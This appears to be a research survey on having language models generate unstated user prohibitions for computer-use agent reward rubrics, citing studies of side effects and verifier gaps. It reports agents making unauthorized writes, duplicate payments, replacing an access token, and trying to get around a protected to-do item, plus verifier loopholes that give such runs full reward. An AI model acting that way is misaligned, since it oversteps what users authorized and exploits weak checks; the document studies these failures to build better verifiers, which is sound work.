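# Generating unstated user constraints from task instructions for agent reward rubrics

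## Task instructions, rubrics and what users leave unsaid

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a browser or other software on a person's behalf. It looks at the screen, clicks, types and submits forms until it judges the job finished. Its instructions are usually short. Suppose a user types "book the cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston on June 3rd", and the agent attempts the task twice, starting from the same clean state each time. On the first attempt, it finds the lowest fare, pays, and stops. On the second, it pays the same fare, but the confirmation page loads slowly, so it goes back and pays again. Both attempts get the user the right ticket at the right price, but the second also leaves the user with a duplicate booking and a second charge on the card.

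Almost anyone would call a double booking a mistake, even if the user never said to book only once. Without saying so, the user also expects the agent to leave the saved card alone and skip the travel insurance. Developers who grade agents, or train them on the grades, would like the grades to reflect these unstated conditions. One way is to have a language model read the instruction and write the conditions as prohibitions, things the agent must not do or change. Whether a model can do this well enough to be useful is an open question.

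### From a run to a reward

Each attempt at a task is called a run or trajectory. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as a sequence s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T, where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action such as a click. A verifier is any program or model that decides whether a run passes. Where developers control the software, the verifier can be a few ordinary tests on the database. On a live airline site they cannot query the bookings, so they mostly use a judge, a language model that verifies the run from evidence such as the screenshots and the list of actions.

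A verifier can pass a bad run (a false positive) or fail a good one (a false negative). Success-only judging checks only whether the requested result came about, so it always produces a false positive on the double booking.

A rubric breaks the verdict into a list of separately scored items. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic way of turning such a list into a number. For a task x and a run y,

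reward(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

where each c is an item, s is the score the run earns on that item, and w is the item's weight. The Universal Verifier, the judge that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and Browserbase, works in much this way. It generates its rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run, gives each item a maximum number of points, and divides the points earned by the points available. It also returns a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

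In a hypothetical example, the flight rubric gives 4 points for the right route and date, 4 for the lowest fare and 2 for an issued ticket. The clean run and the double-booking run both score 10 out of 10. If the rubric also gives 5 points for "no more than one booking", the clean run scores 15 out of 15 and the double-booking run scores 10 out of 15, or about 0.67.

In reinforcement learning, that gap is the training signal. The agent attempts a task many times, the verifier scores every run, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely. Shan and Shao give the standard objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. If two runs earn the same reward, the reward provides no basis for favoring one over the other.

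Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, found a case similar to the double booking. In one task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one by hand, creating a fourth, and the benchmark's tests passed both runs. Three reinforcement learning methods that train on AppWorld compute their rewards from those tests, so they would give both runs the maximum reward. Such training would neither discourage nor encourage duplicate requests. Abrich derived this from the reward formulas, without training an agent.

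Verifiers' verdicts can also be used to train an agent without reinforcement learning. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model attempt the tasks, then trained a smaller model to imitate the runs that passed the verifiers. Runs on live websites needed a rubric score of at least 0.8 from the Universal Verifier and passes from two other verifiers. By the 0.8 threshold alone, the invented rubric would accept the double booking without the extra item (1.00) and reject it with the item (0.67). A false positive does more direct harm here than in Abrich's case, because the smaller model learns from each recorded step, including the second payment.

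### What must change and what must stay the same

Abrich describes a correct run as one that makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. The requested change is the task's postcondition. For example, after the run, a ticket exists for the right route and date at the lowest fare. The requirement that everything else stay the same is the frame condition. An extra copy of a requested record violates the frame condition, so a test that only looks for a correct ticket can miss a duplicate. Any lasting change that the user did not ask for is a side effect.

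The distinction is much older than computer-use agents. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, working on how to describe actions in formal logic, tried to prove that a person could look up a number in a telephone book, dial it and get into conversation. The proof failed until they added the premise that the person still has the telephone after looking up the number. With n actions and m facts about the world, a proof could require m times n such premises. *The Frame Problem Today* (McCarthy, 1987) defines the frame problem as how to avoid stating everything that an action does not change. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the problem in descriptions of what a program procedure should do.

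In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe the same problem in agents that learn from reward. Their example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could break many other things, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalize them all. They write that the designer should have asked for something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

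Their argument also applies to Abrich's neutral duplicate. An agent trained on a narrow objective may cause a large disruption to gain even a tiny advantage on the task. If paying again whenever a page is slow sometimes rescues a booking that would otherwise have failed, success-only judging rewards the habit of retrying, even though it also produces duplicates.

One of the two ways to write down a frame condition is an authorization set, an explicit list of the changes a task permits, with every other change counted as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses one in a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, where agents fairly often finish the job but also change something extra. Its checker collects every successful write in a run, subtracts the authorized ones and a small allowance for bookkeeping, and counts the rest as damage. When a request fits two targets equally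 well, the authorized set is empty, because the agent should ask before it writes anything. Awadallah and colleagues used a similar method on replica websites, comparing the database before and after the run and having a language model judge whether the difference matched the intended change and nothing else.

An authorization set has the large advantage of covering disruptions that nobody thought of. But somebody has to decide which changes it allows, and some changes outside the request are legitimate. For example, a booking may also trigger a confirmation email and use up a seat. Checking changes against the set also requires access to the stored data, which the developer doesn't have on a live airline site. The alternative is to list prohibitions, which a judge can check against the screenshots and actions. That list covers only what its writer thought of, so its usefulness depends heavily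 on how predictable the side effects are.

### The unstated constraints of the flight task

An unstated constraint is a condition the user expects to hold but did not put in the instruction. In the flight example, the unstated constraints that are naturally written as prohibitions fall into six kinds.

| Kind | Prohibition in the flight task |
|---|---|
| Number of copies | Do not make more than one booking. |
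| Stored account data | Do not replace the saved card. |
| Added purchases | Do not buy travel insurance. |
| Disclosure of personal data | Do not enter a passport number if the booking does not require one. |
| Messages to other people | Do not send the itinerary to the user's contacts. |
| Steps that cannot be undone | Do not cancel a reservation the user already holds. |

The same kinds of constraint apply to tasks other than booking flights. Rosset and colleagues assume that users forgive a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 but not a warranty they never asked for, which is similar to unrequested travel insurance. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives a calendar example of unwanted messages, in which the user asks the agent to move a review to 11am and the agent also sends unsolicited invitations to the external partners on the event. For personal data, *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes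 a prompt instructing the agent to put into an outgoing message or order only what the user mentioned or what the action unambiguously needs. Amodei and colleagues made the general point that a robot should avoid knocking over furniture whatever its task. The main reason to think a model could write a useful list of constraints from a one-sentence instruction is that the same kinds recur across tasks.

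The kinds overlap. Buying a duplicate of a non-refundable ticket, for example, is also a step that cannot be undone. Prohibiting irreversible steps is also awkward because the task itself may require one, such as paying for a flight. Awadallah and colleagues treat "Please book me a flight" as a request without permission to submit the purchase, so the agent must fill in the form and then ask. If the user adds "You have my permission to submit the purchase", the agent should collect any missing details and go ahead. A safety prompt reprinted in *Morae* (2025) sets a similar rule. The agent must ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, deletions and messages, but not before it puts something in a cart. Some users will find the extra question reassuring, while others will find it unnecessary because they already asked the agent to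 book. The constraint is therefore not to take the step without asking, and reasonable people differ about when it applies.

Users also leave positive requirements unsaid. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 test scenarios around things users expect but never state, and sorted them into four categories. Two of these, irreversible actions and privacy, are similar to what the table above covers. The other two cover goals the agent should infer and adjustments for users' needs, such as larger fonts for someone with impaired vision. Their rubrics mix actions the agent must take with actions it must avoid, such as deleting files marked as favorites. A rubric can therefore include prohibitions alongside other items, but even a complete list of prohibitions would leave out some of what the user wants.

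### Why users leave so much out

People also leave constraints unstated when they talk to each other. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) credits the philosopher Paul Grice and the linguist George Zipf with the principle that speakers say only what their listeners cannot supply for themselves. A customer who told a human travel agent to buy only one ticket, not to change her home address and not to write to her relatives would sound rude, or as if an agent had treated her badly before. She leaves these instructions out because she thinks they are obvious.

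Users also leave out preferences that would not be obvious to a stranger. *Inferring the Unspoken* gives the example of an agent told to "prepare an apple", which must decide whether to wash or cut it and where to put it, and people differ on such choices. In the flight example, such preferences include an aisle seat or an airline the user refuses to fly with. In the paper's benchmark of 290 preferences, the strongest models planned some kinds of task almost without error when the preference was stated in words, but did much worse when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations. The benchmark covers preferences of embodied agents' users, not prohibitions for a browser, but it suggests that a list written from the instruction alone can cover what nearly every user would expect, and would include one user's habits only by luck.

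*AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from underspecified tasks, reports that unclear constraints weaken compliance and that agents seldom ask about them. It advises users to state, before delegating, which data the agent may access, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. The advice is sensible but untested as an intervention, and users would have to spell out what they can leave unsaid in ordinary speech. A generated list of constraints would shift that work from the user to the developer.

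### Two questions about a generated list

A language model writing the list for the flight would need to include most of what the user would object to and little else. Omitting a prohibition leaves room for a false positive, and inventing one can produce a false negative. For example, "do not create an account" would fail a good run on a site that sells only to members.

Even a good list of unstated constraints may not make a rubric's scores more accurate, because the judge still has to notice a violation, such as a second payment, among dozens of screenshots. An alternative is to look for side effects after the run. Rosset and colleagues chose this method for the Universal Verifier, arguing that side effects often cannot be anticipated before the attempt and that rubrics are not designed to list every way a task can go wrong. Their judge makes a separate pass over the finished run and adds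 what it finds to the score. They are clearly right about some side effects, since nobody can foresee from the instruction that one airline's checkout page will enroll the customer in a paid membership. But a double booking can be anticipated, because anyone who has read the instruction knows that the user wants only one ticket.

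## What judging by task success alone lets through

A judge that checks only task success passes the double booking every time. If agents finish the job but do something similar in one run in ten thousand, a developer can probably ignore it, but at one run in ten, many of the grades are wrong. The most careful count of such runs so far comes from office software rather than websites.

### Unauthorized changes in office tasks

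SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, has 201 tasks involving email, a calendar and a ticket system, the software in which support staff track problems. Every task has a starting state (for example, an inbox with particular messages in it), a list of goal conditions and an authorization set. A program grades the runs without any help from a language model. It reduces each successful write, meaning an action that changed stored data, to five facts: the tool, the action, the record, the fields that changed, and whether the change reached anyone outside the workspace. Subtracting the permitted writes leaves what the paper calls collateral damage:

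CD(run) = W(run) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

Here W(run) is the set of writes in the run, A_explicit is the task's authorization set, A_implicit is the allowance for bookkeeping, and the backslash means "leaving out". The only bookkeeping allowed is marking an email as read when the agent replies to, forwards or files it. Every calendar and ticket change needs explicit authorization.

The program checks the goal separately, by replaying the writes on the starting state and testing whether the goal conditions hold. In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent email about an API timeout. The authorization set allows only a reply to the sender. Four of the eleven models in the study sent the reply and then added a comment to a ticket about the same complaint. Judging by task success alone would pass all four runs, even though the comment is outside the authorization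 set.

Each task contains one of four kinds of trap. The last column below gives the share of runs with at least one unauthorized write.

| Trap | Request | What the agent finds | Unauthorized write | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email | Two emails from Alice with that subject | Forwarding one without asking | 38.8% |
| Mis-targeting | Reply to the latest packet request | An older request and a look-alike from another sender | Replying to either of those | 7.8% |
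| Cascade | Move the April 22 review to 11am | External partners on the event | Sending them unsolicited invitations | 6.5% |
| Overreach | Reply to the customer's outage email | A linked internal ticket | Also commenting on the ticket | 11.0% |

Each model attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs in total. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 89.2% of the runs reached the goal and 15.2% made at least one unauthorized write. Among the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% made at least one.

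The 12.8% overstates the problem of side effects in finished work. The ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, because the agent should ask a question, so every run on them counts as reaching the goal by default. Of the 252 runs that reached the goal and made an unauthorized write, the agent guessed what an ambiguous request meant in 192. Guessing is a fault, and the models did it even though they were instructed to ask. But the 12.8% is weak evidence of how often an agent does something extra when it knows exactly what the user wants, as in the double booking.

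On the 156 tasks with a clear request, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1%, 95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%) included an unauthorized write. These 60 runs came from ten of the eleven models. Another 85 runs included an unauthorized write but also missed the goal, so judging by success alone would already reject them. If a developer trained a smaller model to imitate the successful runs on clear requests, about one training example in 25 would include an unauthorized write.

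A model's success rate is also a poor guide to how careful it is. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek made unauthorized writes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

The designers combined the traps with four arrangements of the surrounding data. The record the user means can stand more or less alone (independent), belong to a series, thread or parent ticket (dependent), involve outside recipients (externally reachable), or have related records in another tool (cross-tool). The paper reports unauthorized writes in 22.1% of runs on dependent tasks and 21.0% on cross-tool tasks, against 11.0% on externally reachable and 9.4% on independent ones. The ambiguous tasks account for the whole difference. Without them, the rates calculated from the published figures are 8.5% for dependent tasks, 6.9% for cross-tool, 9.1% for externally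 reachable and 9.1% for independent. Related records seem to make agents worse at handling ambiguity, but these rates give no sign that they lead to more unauthorized writes when the request is clear.

### Which extra changes people mind

It's debatable whether a comment on a linked ticket is damage. Many managers would be pleased if an assistant answered a complaint and then made a note of it. SABench's program counts the comment as a violation because the user didn't ask for it, and the paper acknowledges that this is one possible policy among several.

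*Task Success Is Not Enough* had three outside annotators judge whether the user had authorized each of 106 possible writes, without seeing the program's verdicts. A majority answered yes or no for 78 of the writes and agreed with the program on 72 of those. In all six disagreements, the majority allowed a write that the program had flagged, so the program is too strict if anything.

The other 28 writes, over a quarter of the total, had no clear majority, and the annotators answered "unsure" in 75 of their 318 ratings. This lack of agreement about what the user would accept limits how accurate any list of unstated constraints can be. People also disagreed with some of the ambiguity labels. They thought a question was necessary in only 10 of the 13 tasks labeled ambiguous, and they wanted one in 8 of the 48 tasks labeled clear.

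The paper also recalculates the results under three looser policies. Allowing more bookkeeping removes only 12 of the 421 unauthorized writes. Allowing any extra operation on a record the agent already had permission to change lowers the share of runs with a violation only from 15.2% to 13.3%, because most violations involve records the agent had no permission to change. On clear requests, 103 of the 148 flagged writes were to such records.

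Counting only the writes that reach outsiders makes a much bigger difference, halving the overall violation rate to 7.6%. Outside the ambiguous tasks, only 2.0% of runs still have a violation. The clear tasks would therefore seem fairly safe to someone concerned mainly with stray messages to customers, though even 2.0% is a lot for an agent that answers hundreds of emails a day.

### Telling the agent to be careful

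A developer could try to prevent side effects with a better prompt, without changing how runs are graded. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tests two such prompts on 115 tasks: all 45 ambiguous ones and the 70 clear ones with dependent or cross-tool data. One tells the agent to stop and ask before it writes to anyone outside the workspace or to a target the user didn't name. The other tells it to list all its intended writes before making any. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs with an unauthorized write, then the share that reached the goal.

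| Model | Original prompt | Ask first | List writes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% / 95.7% | 5.2% / 79.1% | 13.0% / 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% / 93.9% | 12.2% / 80.0% | 20.0% / 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% / 97.4% | 7.0% / 84.3% | 13.0% / 95.7% |

Asking first cut unauthorized writes by half or more for every model, but the goal rate fell by 13 to 17 points. Listing the writes lowered the goal rate less, but the reduction in violations was statistically significant only for Qwen. Judged by task success alone, both prompts seem only to make the agent worse. If a developer used the success score as a reward, training would tend to push the agent back toward acting without asking.

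Part of the lost success is an artifact of the test, which has no simulated user to answer the agent's questions. A run on a clear task fails as soon as the agent stops to ask, even if a real user would have said yes and let the agent finish. Needless questions are still a nuisance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorized writes in the main study, at 5.5%, but stopped to ask on 17.3% of the clear tasks, more than any other model.

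Both prompts are policies that apply to every task, so the study leaves open whether prohibitions written for a particular task, such as "do not comment on the ticket", would prevent as many side effects with fewer interruptions.

### Duplicates that pass AppWorld's tests

Some benchmark designers try to catch side effects. AppWorld's tests check which database tables changed. WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, uses a script in the page to detect changes to fields outside the task. Abrich used mutation testing to measure how well these defenses work. In this method from software engineering, the tester plants a fault and sees whether the tests catch it.

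The procedure starts from a task's reference solution, which the verifier accepts. Abrich edited it by hand in one place, such as by omitting or repeating the last write, and ran the edited version from a clean start. A separate check inspected the stored data before the verifier graded the run. The check is needed because some repeated actions have no further effect. For example, when a run liked the same song twice, the database recorded no additional write, so passing that run was not a fault in the tests.

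Both verifiers were good at rejecting runs in which the requested work was missing or wrong. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 such runs. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and the other nine were harmless because the field that the edit left out defaulted to the correct value. The verifiers also rejected all 118 runs that completed a nearly identical task, such as one with a different amount or recipient.

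The tests were much worse at catching extra changes. Abrich repeated the last write in 48 correct AppWorld runs, and 39 of the edited runs still passed. In 33 of these, the repeat added no counted write, so six are confirmed false positives. Three come from versions of a task to send coworkers payment requests after a dinner, and three from versions of a task to add songs to a music queue.

Duplicates pass in both tasks because no test counts the new records. The payment tests put the requests into a lookup table with one entry per coworker, then compare the table with what the coworkers owe. A second request to the same coworker goes into the same entry, so the table still looks correct. The song-queue tests compare sets of songs, and a set can't contain the same song twice.

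Abrich fixed each task by adding one assertion. The payments assertion requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money, and the music assertion requires the queue to grow by exactly the number of songs the user asked for. With these assertions, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs. They also passed 13 earlier real-agent runs that the original tests had accepted.

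One of those 13 agents had also started playing music, which nobody had asked for. Neither the original tests nor the repaired ones caught this. The new assertion in effect prohibits only adding a song more often than requested, so it doesn't catch other side effects.

### What the duplicate earns in training

The run with the duplicate payment request passes all four of the task's tests, as does the correct run. The three published methods that would give the duplicate full reward all report training on 90 AppWorld tasks. The released training set also has 90 tasks, including the three payment tasks.

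CANOPY gives a reward of 1 if every test passes, so both runs earn 1. Entropy-Preserving RL uses the fraction of tests passed, and both runs earn 4/4. ProCredit adds a bonus based on how many of the initially failing tests now pass, and that number is the same for both runs. Any method that calculates its reward only from the test verdicts would give both runs the same total, although it could distribute that total differently among the steps of a run, as Abrich points out.

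The song-queue tasks are in a development set, not the training set. Several methods use that development set to decide which version of a trained agent to keep. An agent that queued every song twice would not score lower in that comparison either.

### A warning that disappears on submission

WorkArena's defense fails for a different reason. When an agent fills in a form, a script monitors the fields that the task doesn't mention and sets a flag if one of them changes. The verifier gives a reward of zero if it finds the flag. But the flag is stored in the page, and submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag.

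Abrich compared pairs of runs in which one filled only the requested fields and the other also filled one extra field. WorkArena's verifier, called once after submission, passed both runs in all 36 valid pairs, even though the extra value was in the saved record each time. Abrich scheduled 84 pairs, but 48 failed for technical reasons, such as hidden or read-only fields. The valid pairs cover 12 fields on two kinds of form, so this result doesn't show that WorkArena misses every extra field.

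A second experiment called the verifier after every field entry, so it could find the flag before the page reloaded. This caught the extra field in all 12 runs that filled it first. When the extra field came last, the verifier caught all four drop-down menus but none of the eight text or reference fields (a reference field links to another record). According to Abrich, a drop-down reports a change as soon as the agent picks an option, while a text field reports it only when the cursor leaves the field. If the text field is last, the cursor leaves it when the agent clicks "submit", and the page with the flag disappears a moment later.

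An agent can get full reward or none for the same unrequested change, depending on the order in which it fills in the form. A copy of the verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

This affects training too. Vattikonda and colleagues, whose work Abrich cites, trained agents on 24 WorkArena tasks that include these forms. They don't say whether the verifier ran after every step. Abrich's results imply that some runs with an extra field would earn full reward even if it did.

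Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, so the audit found gaps of this kind partly by design. But Abrich also describes an independent audit by Sun with a similar result. Sun altered the final data of correct runs in three benchmarks, and the verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes outside the requested task.

### Side effects that nobody planted

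Every SABench task contains a trap, and Abrich inserted each fault by hand. There is much less evidence on how often side effects occur when nobody tries to provoke them.

In AppWorld's own archive of agent runs, Abrich found 249 in which an agent created a payment request. In 29 of them, the agent made the same request twice, and at least six of those left two identical requests in the database. So agents send duplicates without being prompted to, and fairly often on this kind of task. However, all 29 runs failed AppWorld's tests. In nine of them, one of the failed tests counted new payment requests, a test the audited payment task lacked. The other 20 failed only for other reasons. The archive therefore has no example of a run that passed despite a duplicate request, but it also has no runs on the tasks where Abrich found the missing check.

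Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, looked for side effects in ordinary business tasks on ServiceNow, the software-development platform GitLab and the business-management system ERPNext. They graded the runs on task success alone, then checked 5,825 runs for other changes the agents had tried to make. About half the runs came from "terminal" agents, which write their own commands to the platform, and half from "tool-use" agents, which choose from a fixed list of operations.

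Some of the tasks only ask for information, so any write is unrequested. The terminal agents attempted one on 9 of 465 such tasks (1.9%), and the tool-use agents on 2 of 466 (0.4%). In the clearest case, the user asked for a news feed's access token. Agents built on three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one, which could have cut off anything still using the old one.

Bechard and colleagues also checked 200 tasks that ask for a single new record. The terminal agents created two records on two of these tasks, and the tool-use agents never did. One of the two duplicates passed because the verifier only checked that a matching problem report existed. This is essentially the same error as the double booking, and it happened in a normal, unedited run.

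Duplicates were rare even though the terminal agents often retried. They sent two or more writes to the same address on 61.8% of their tasks, but the platforms refused 31% of all their attempts, and a refused attempt changes nothing. Retrying on an airline's checkout page might charge the user twice, since the first payment may have gone through before the agent tries again.

These rates are lower than SABench's 4.1%, but the studies counted different things. A SABench task puts a tempting ticket or look-alike email next to the right one, while a request for information gives the agent no obvious reason to write any data. On tasks that did call for a change, Bechard and colleagues counted duplicates in only one group, and they didn't count unrelated edits. They also worked from the agents' requests and the platforms' replies, without comparing the stored data before and after. They acknowledge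 that measuring side effects properly would require verifiers that check for the absence of unrequested changes.

They left browser agents out of the audit because they could not tell from the logs which clicks had changed something. A click that submits a form looks the same in the log as a click that opens a menu.

The Universal Verifier deals with this by examining screenshots. Rosset and colleagues applied it to 2,957 runs on three web benchmarks and sorted the failures it found into types. In one example, the user asked the agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent added the sensor to the cart. But side-effect counts from this kind of study tend to be low, for reasons that have little to do with how careful the agents are.

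One reason is that agents on live websites often can't do much damage. An agent without login details gets stuck before it reaches the saved card. Even when the task is to buy something, the agent may not be supposed to complete the purchase. For example, one task is to find the best men's face wash and buy it on Amazon, but the rubric requires the agent to stop before the purchase becomes final, so an agent that does this can't pay twice.

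The Universal Verifier also defines side effects more narrowly. Its separate pass adds only those that have material consequences and that the rubric hasn't already penalized, so it doesn't count an unwanted purchase again if the rubric covers it. Rosset and colleagues also classify going past the point where the agent should have stopped as a separate type of failure, which may include some unauthorized purchases. A judge working from screenshots can miss a change that never appears on the screen, whereas SABench's program has a record of every write.

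None of these figures is a rate from ordinary use, so averaging them or taking one as the risk for a flight-booking agent would be a mistake. Measuring that risk would require ordinary users' requests, working accounts with real permission to spend money, and a complete record of what changed, and none of these studies had all three.

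## How a language model turns an instruction into prohibitions

Some of the side effects agents cause are predictable, and a developer can prohibit them in the rubric before the agent starts. The developer could write the prohibitions for a single task by hand, but training can involve thousands of tasks, so a language model has to write them.

The model receives the instruction, sometimes with other material, and a prompt that describes what sort of items to write. It returns a list, usually in a format that a program can read. A clean-up step then splits, merges and rewords the items before they go to the judge. The prompt matters most, because a model asked for the steps of a task will mostly return steps rather than prohibitions.

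### Checklists of subgoals

Some web agents already generate lists from instructions, mainly to track progress. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that scores an agent's actions one at a time. The model turns the instruction into a checklist of subgoals. For each proposed action, it then estimates how far along each subgoal is, counting "in progress" as half of "yes", and averages the results.

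To get training data, Kim and colleagues collected instructions and expert runs from people and had GPT-4o write a checklist from each pair. The checklists combine small steps, such as applying two filters, into broader subgoals, such as "filtering", that still make sense if an agent takes a different route. Most have three to five items. When GPT-4o had to rank one correct action above four wrong ones on WebArena tasks, a checklist raised its score from 59.2 to 69.7, where 100 means the correct action always came first.

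For the flight task, a checklist of this kind might have four steps: search for flights from Seattle to Boston on June 3rd, sort them by price, select the cheapest, and complete the booking. The double-booking run does all four. An expert run could occasionally add something closer to a prohibition, because GPT-4o can turn an expert's click on "no thanks" for an insurance offer into a subgoal. But GPT-4o has no step to work from when the expert never touches the saved card.

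*Avenir-Web* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for outcomes instead of steps. The prompt begins, "Create 2-6 atomic outcome states based STRICTLY on the task description." Each item can have at most ten words. A program then splits compound sentences, removes near-duplicates and marks every item as pending. If the model repeatedly fails to return a valid list, the program substitutes a generic one.

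The flight task might produce "Seattle–Boston flights for June 3rd displayed", "cheapest flight selected" and "booking confirmed". These would work better in a rubric than the list of steps because they apply whichever steps the agent took. But unstated constraints are missing from the task description, so a strict reading rules out nearly all of them. The model might infer "one ticket" from the singular in "the cheapest flight", but it has no basis for an item about insurance or the saved card.

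A strict instruction makes sense because models often invent requirements (phantom criteria). Rosset and colleagues gave the Universal Verifier's rubric generator a similar instruction to prevent this. Asking for prohibitions in a second prompt is probably better than loosening the first.

Avenir-Web and a similar agent, WebOperator, handle risky behavior separately from the checklist. Avenir-Web has a fixed rule against logging in, signing up or entering credentials, and the agent must give up if it reaches a login page. This rule is fine for checking whether a campsite has permits available, but it would stop the agent from booking a flight with a card saved in the user's account.

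*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem et al., 2025) presents an agent that explores several paths through a website. The agent generates a checklist from the instruction and the first page, and separately labels some actions as destructive to track when it can no longer go back. Before an action, it treats pressing Enter and clicking most buttons as potentially destructive. Afterwards, it checks whether the browser sent the type of request that usually changes stored data. But both clicks on "pay" in the double-booking run are destructive, and the user wanted the first payment, so a prohibition has to distinguish between them.

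The checklist format is also a poor fit for prohibitions. A subgoal starts unfinished and becomes finished, while a prohibition such as "no second booking" is met from the start and can be broken at any time. Avenir-Web updates exactly one item after each action, so if the second payment counted toward "booking confirmed", the same update couldn't also record that the payment broke a prohibition.

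### Asking for risks directly

The simplest alternative is to ask the model what could go wrong. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to stop agents from causing harm as they try harder to reach a goal. In one example, the user wants to delete every to-do item with "Test" in the title. One item is protected, so the agent tries to get around the protection by changing the item's status.

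Before the agent starts, LCO uses a "self-thought" prompt to have the model act as an expert on security constraints and brainstorm "what safety constraints the following tasks may have". It then adds these constraints to the task. At each step, LCO generates several possible actions, combines and alters them to get more, and uses GPT-4o to choose the one that best balances safety and usefulness.

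Wan and colleagues tested this in ToolEmu, a set of tasks with simulated tools. They used GPT-4 to detect harmful shortcuts, including attempts that the software blocked. With LCO, the share of flagged runs fell from 31.7% to 7.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 33.1% to 6.3% for Llama 3.1 405B.

The constraints seem to account for much of the drop in the rate. With the self-thought prompt alone, the rate was 7.1% for GPT-3.5 and 2.1% for GPT-4, whose ordinary rate was 22.2%. GPT-4's helpfulness score barely changed (7.57 out of 10 without the prompt, 7.42 with it). However, the paper gives inconsistent rates for the full system with GPT-4 (7.0% in its main results, 0.7% in its comparison of the parts), so it's hard to say how much the search over actions adds.

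These results show that a model's guesses about risk can make an agent safer, but not that they would work in a rubric. The agent reads the constraints before it acts, and even a vague warning may make it more cautious, whereas a judge needs something more specific. Wan and colleagues also didn't measure whether the lists contained the constraints users care about.

Another of their experiments suggests that it matters which model writes the list. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, the tweets became more toxic from one round to the next in 55.7% of cases without constraints, 52.4% with constraints from Qwen2.5-72B, 46.2% with GPT-3.5's own and 36.4% with Llama's. On these numbers, LCO looks fairly sensitive to the quality of the constraints, although Wan and colleagues conclude that it isn't very sensitive. The gap between Llama's list and Qwen's is wider than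 the gap between GPT-3.5's list and no list, though some of this could be noise.

The prompt's wording probably also matters. The self-thought prompt emphasizes privacy, security and compliance, so for the flight task it would likely produce items such as "use only the airline's official site" and "do not share card details with third parties". Those are sensible, but the user is more likely to complain about a second ticket or unwanted insurance. A more direct question would be: "If the agent booked the right flight, what might the user still be annoyed to find afterwards?"

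The prohibitions also depend on what the model is given to read. Wan and colleagues describe a prompt that includes the task and the available tools and asks for three to five constraints, but the version they print includes only the task. A list of tools would help a lot for an agent that works through named operations. If the tools include "add insurance", "update payment method" and "cancel booking", each operation that the task doesn't need suggests a prohibition. A browser agent's tools are clicking, typing and scrolling, from which the model can learn nothing about airlines. It has to rely on general knowledge of how airline sites work, unless the developer also supplies pages or account data.

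### Listing what may change

A developer can also ask which changes the task permits. The answer is an authorization set like those in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. For the flight, the set would contain one new booking, one charge for the fare, and anything that follows automatically, such as a confirmation email.

If a list of prohibitions leaves out insurance, a run that buys insurance passes. If a list of permitted changes leaves out loyalty points, every good run fails on an airline that awards them automatically. The second mistake is easier to find because a developer will notice that no run passes. The missing prohibition goes unnoticed until someone looks closely at a run that bought insurance.

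On a live airline site, a judge still couldn't check such a list against the stored data, but a model could use the list to help write the prohibitions. It could take the permitted booking and alter one detail at a time, by adding a second copy, changing a different reservation, overwriting a stored field or sending the itinerary to somebody else. Abrich edited correct runs in a similar way, but nobody seems to have tried this to generate rubrics.

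Individual items can use the same idea. "The payment covers the fare, taxes and unavoidable fees, and nothing else" rules out every extra on the receipt, including ones nobody thought of, while "No insurance, no seat selection, no lounge pass" rules out only those three.

### Going through fixed kinds of harm

A model asked an open-ended question gives different answers at different times. The developer can get more consistent lists by having the model consider the same kinds of harm for every task, such as the six in the table of flight prohibitions.

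ToolEmu's risk categories are another possible starting point. Wan and colleagues report that privacy leaks account for 19.0% of the risks in its tasks, financial losses for 16.1%, and data loss or corruption for 5.9%. These figures describe the dataset's makeup and are weak evidence of how often agents cause each harm. In the flight task, the categories suggest prohibitions on sharing a passport number unnecessarily (privacy), adding insurance or paying twice (financial loss), and overwriting a saved card (data loss).

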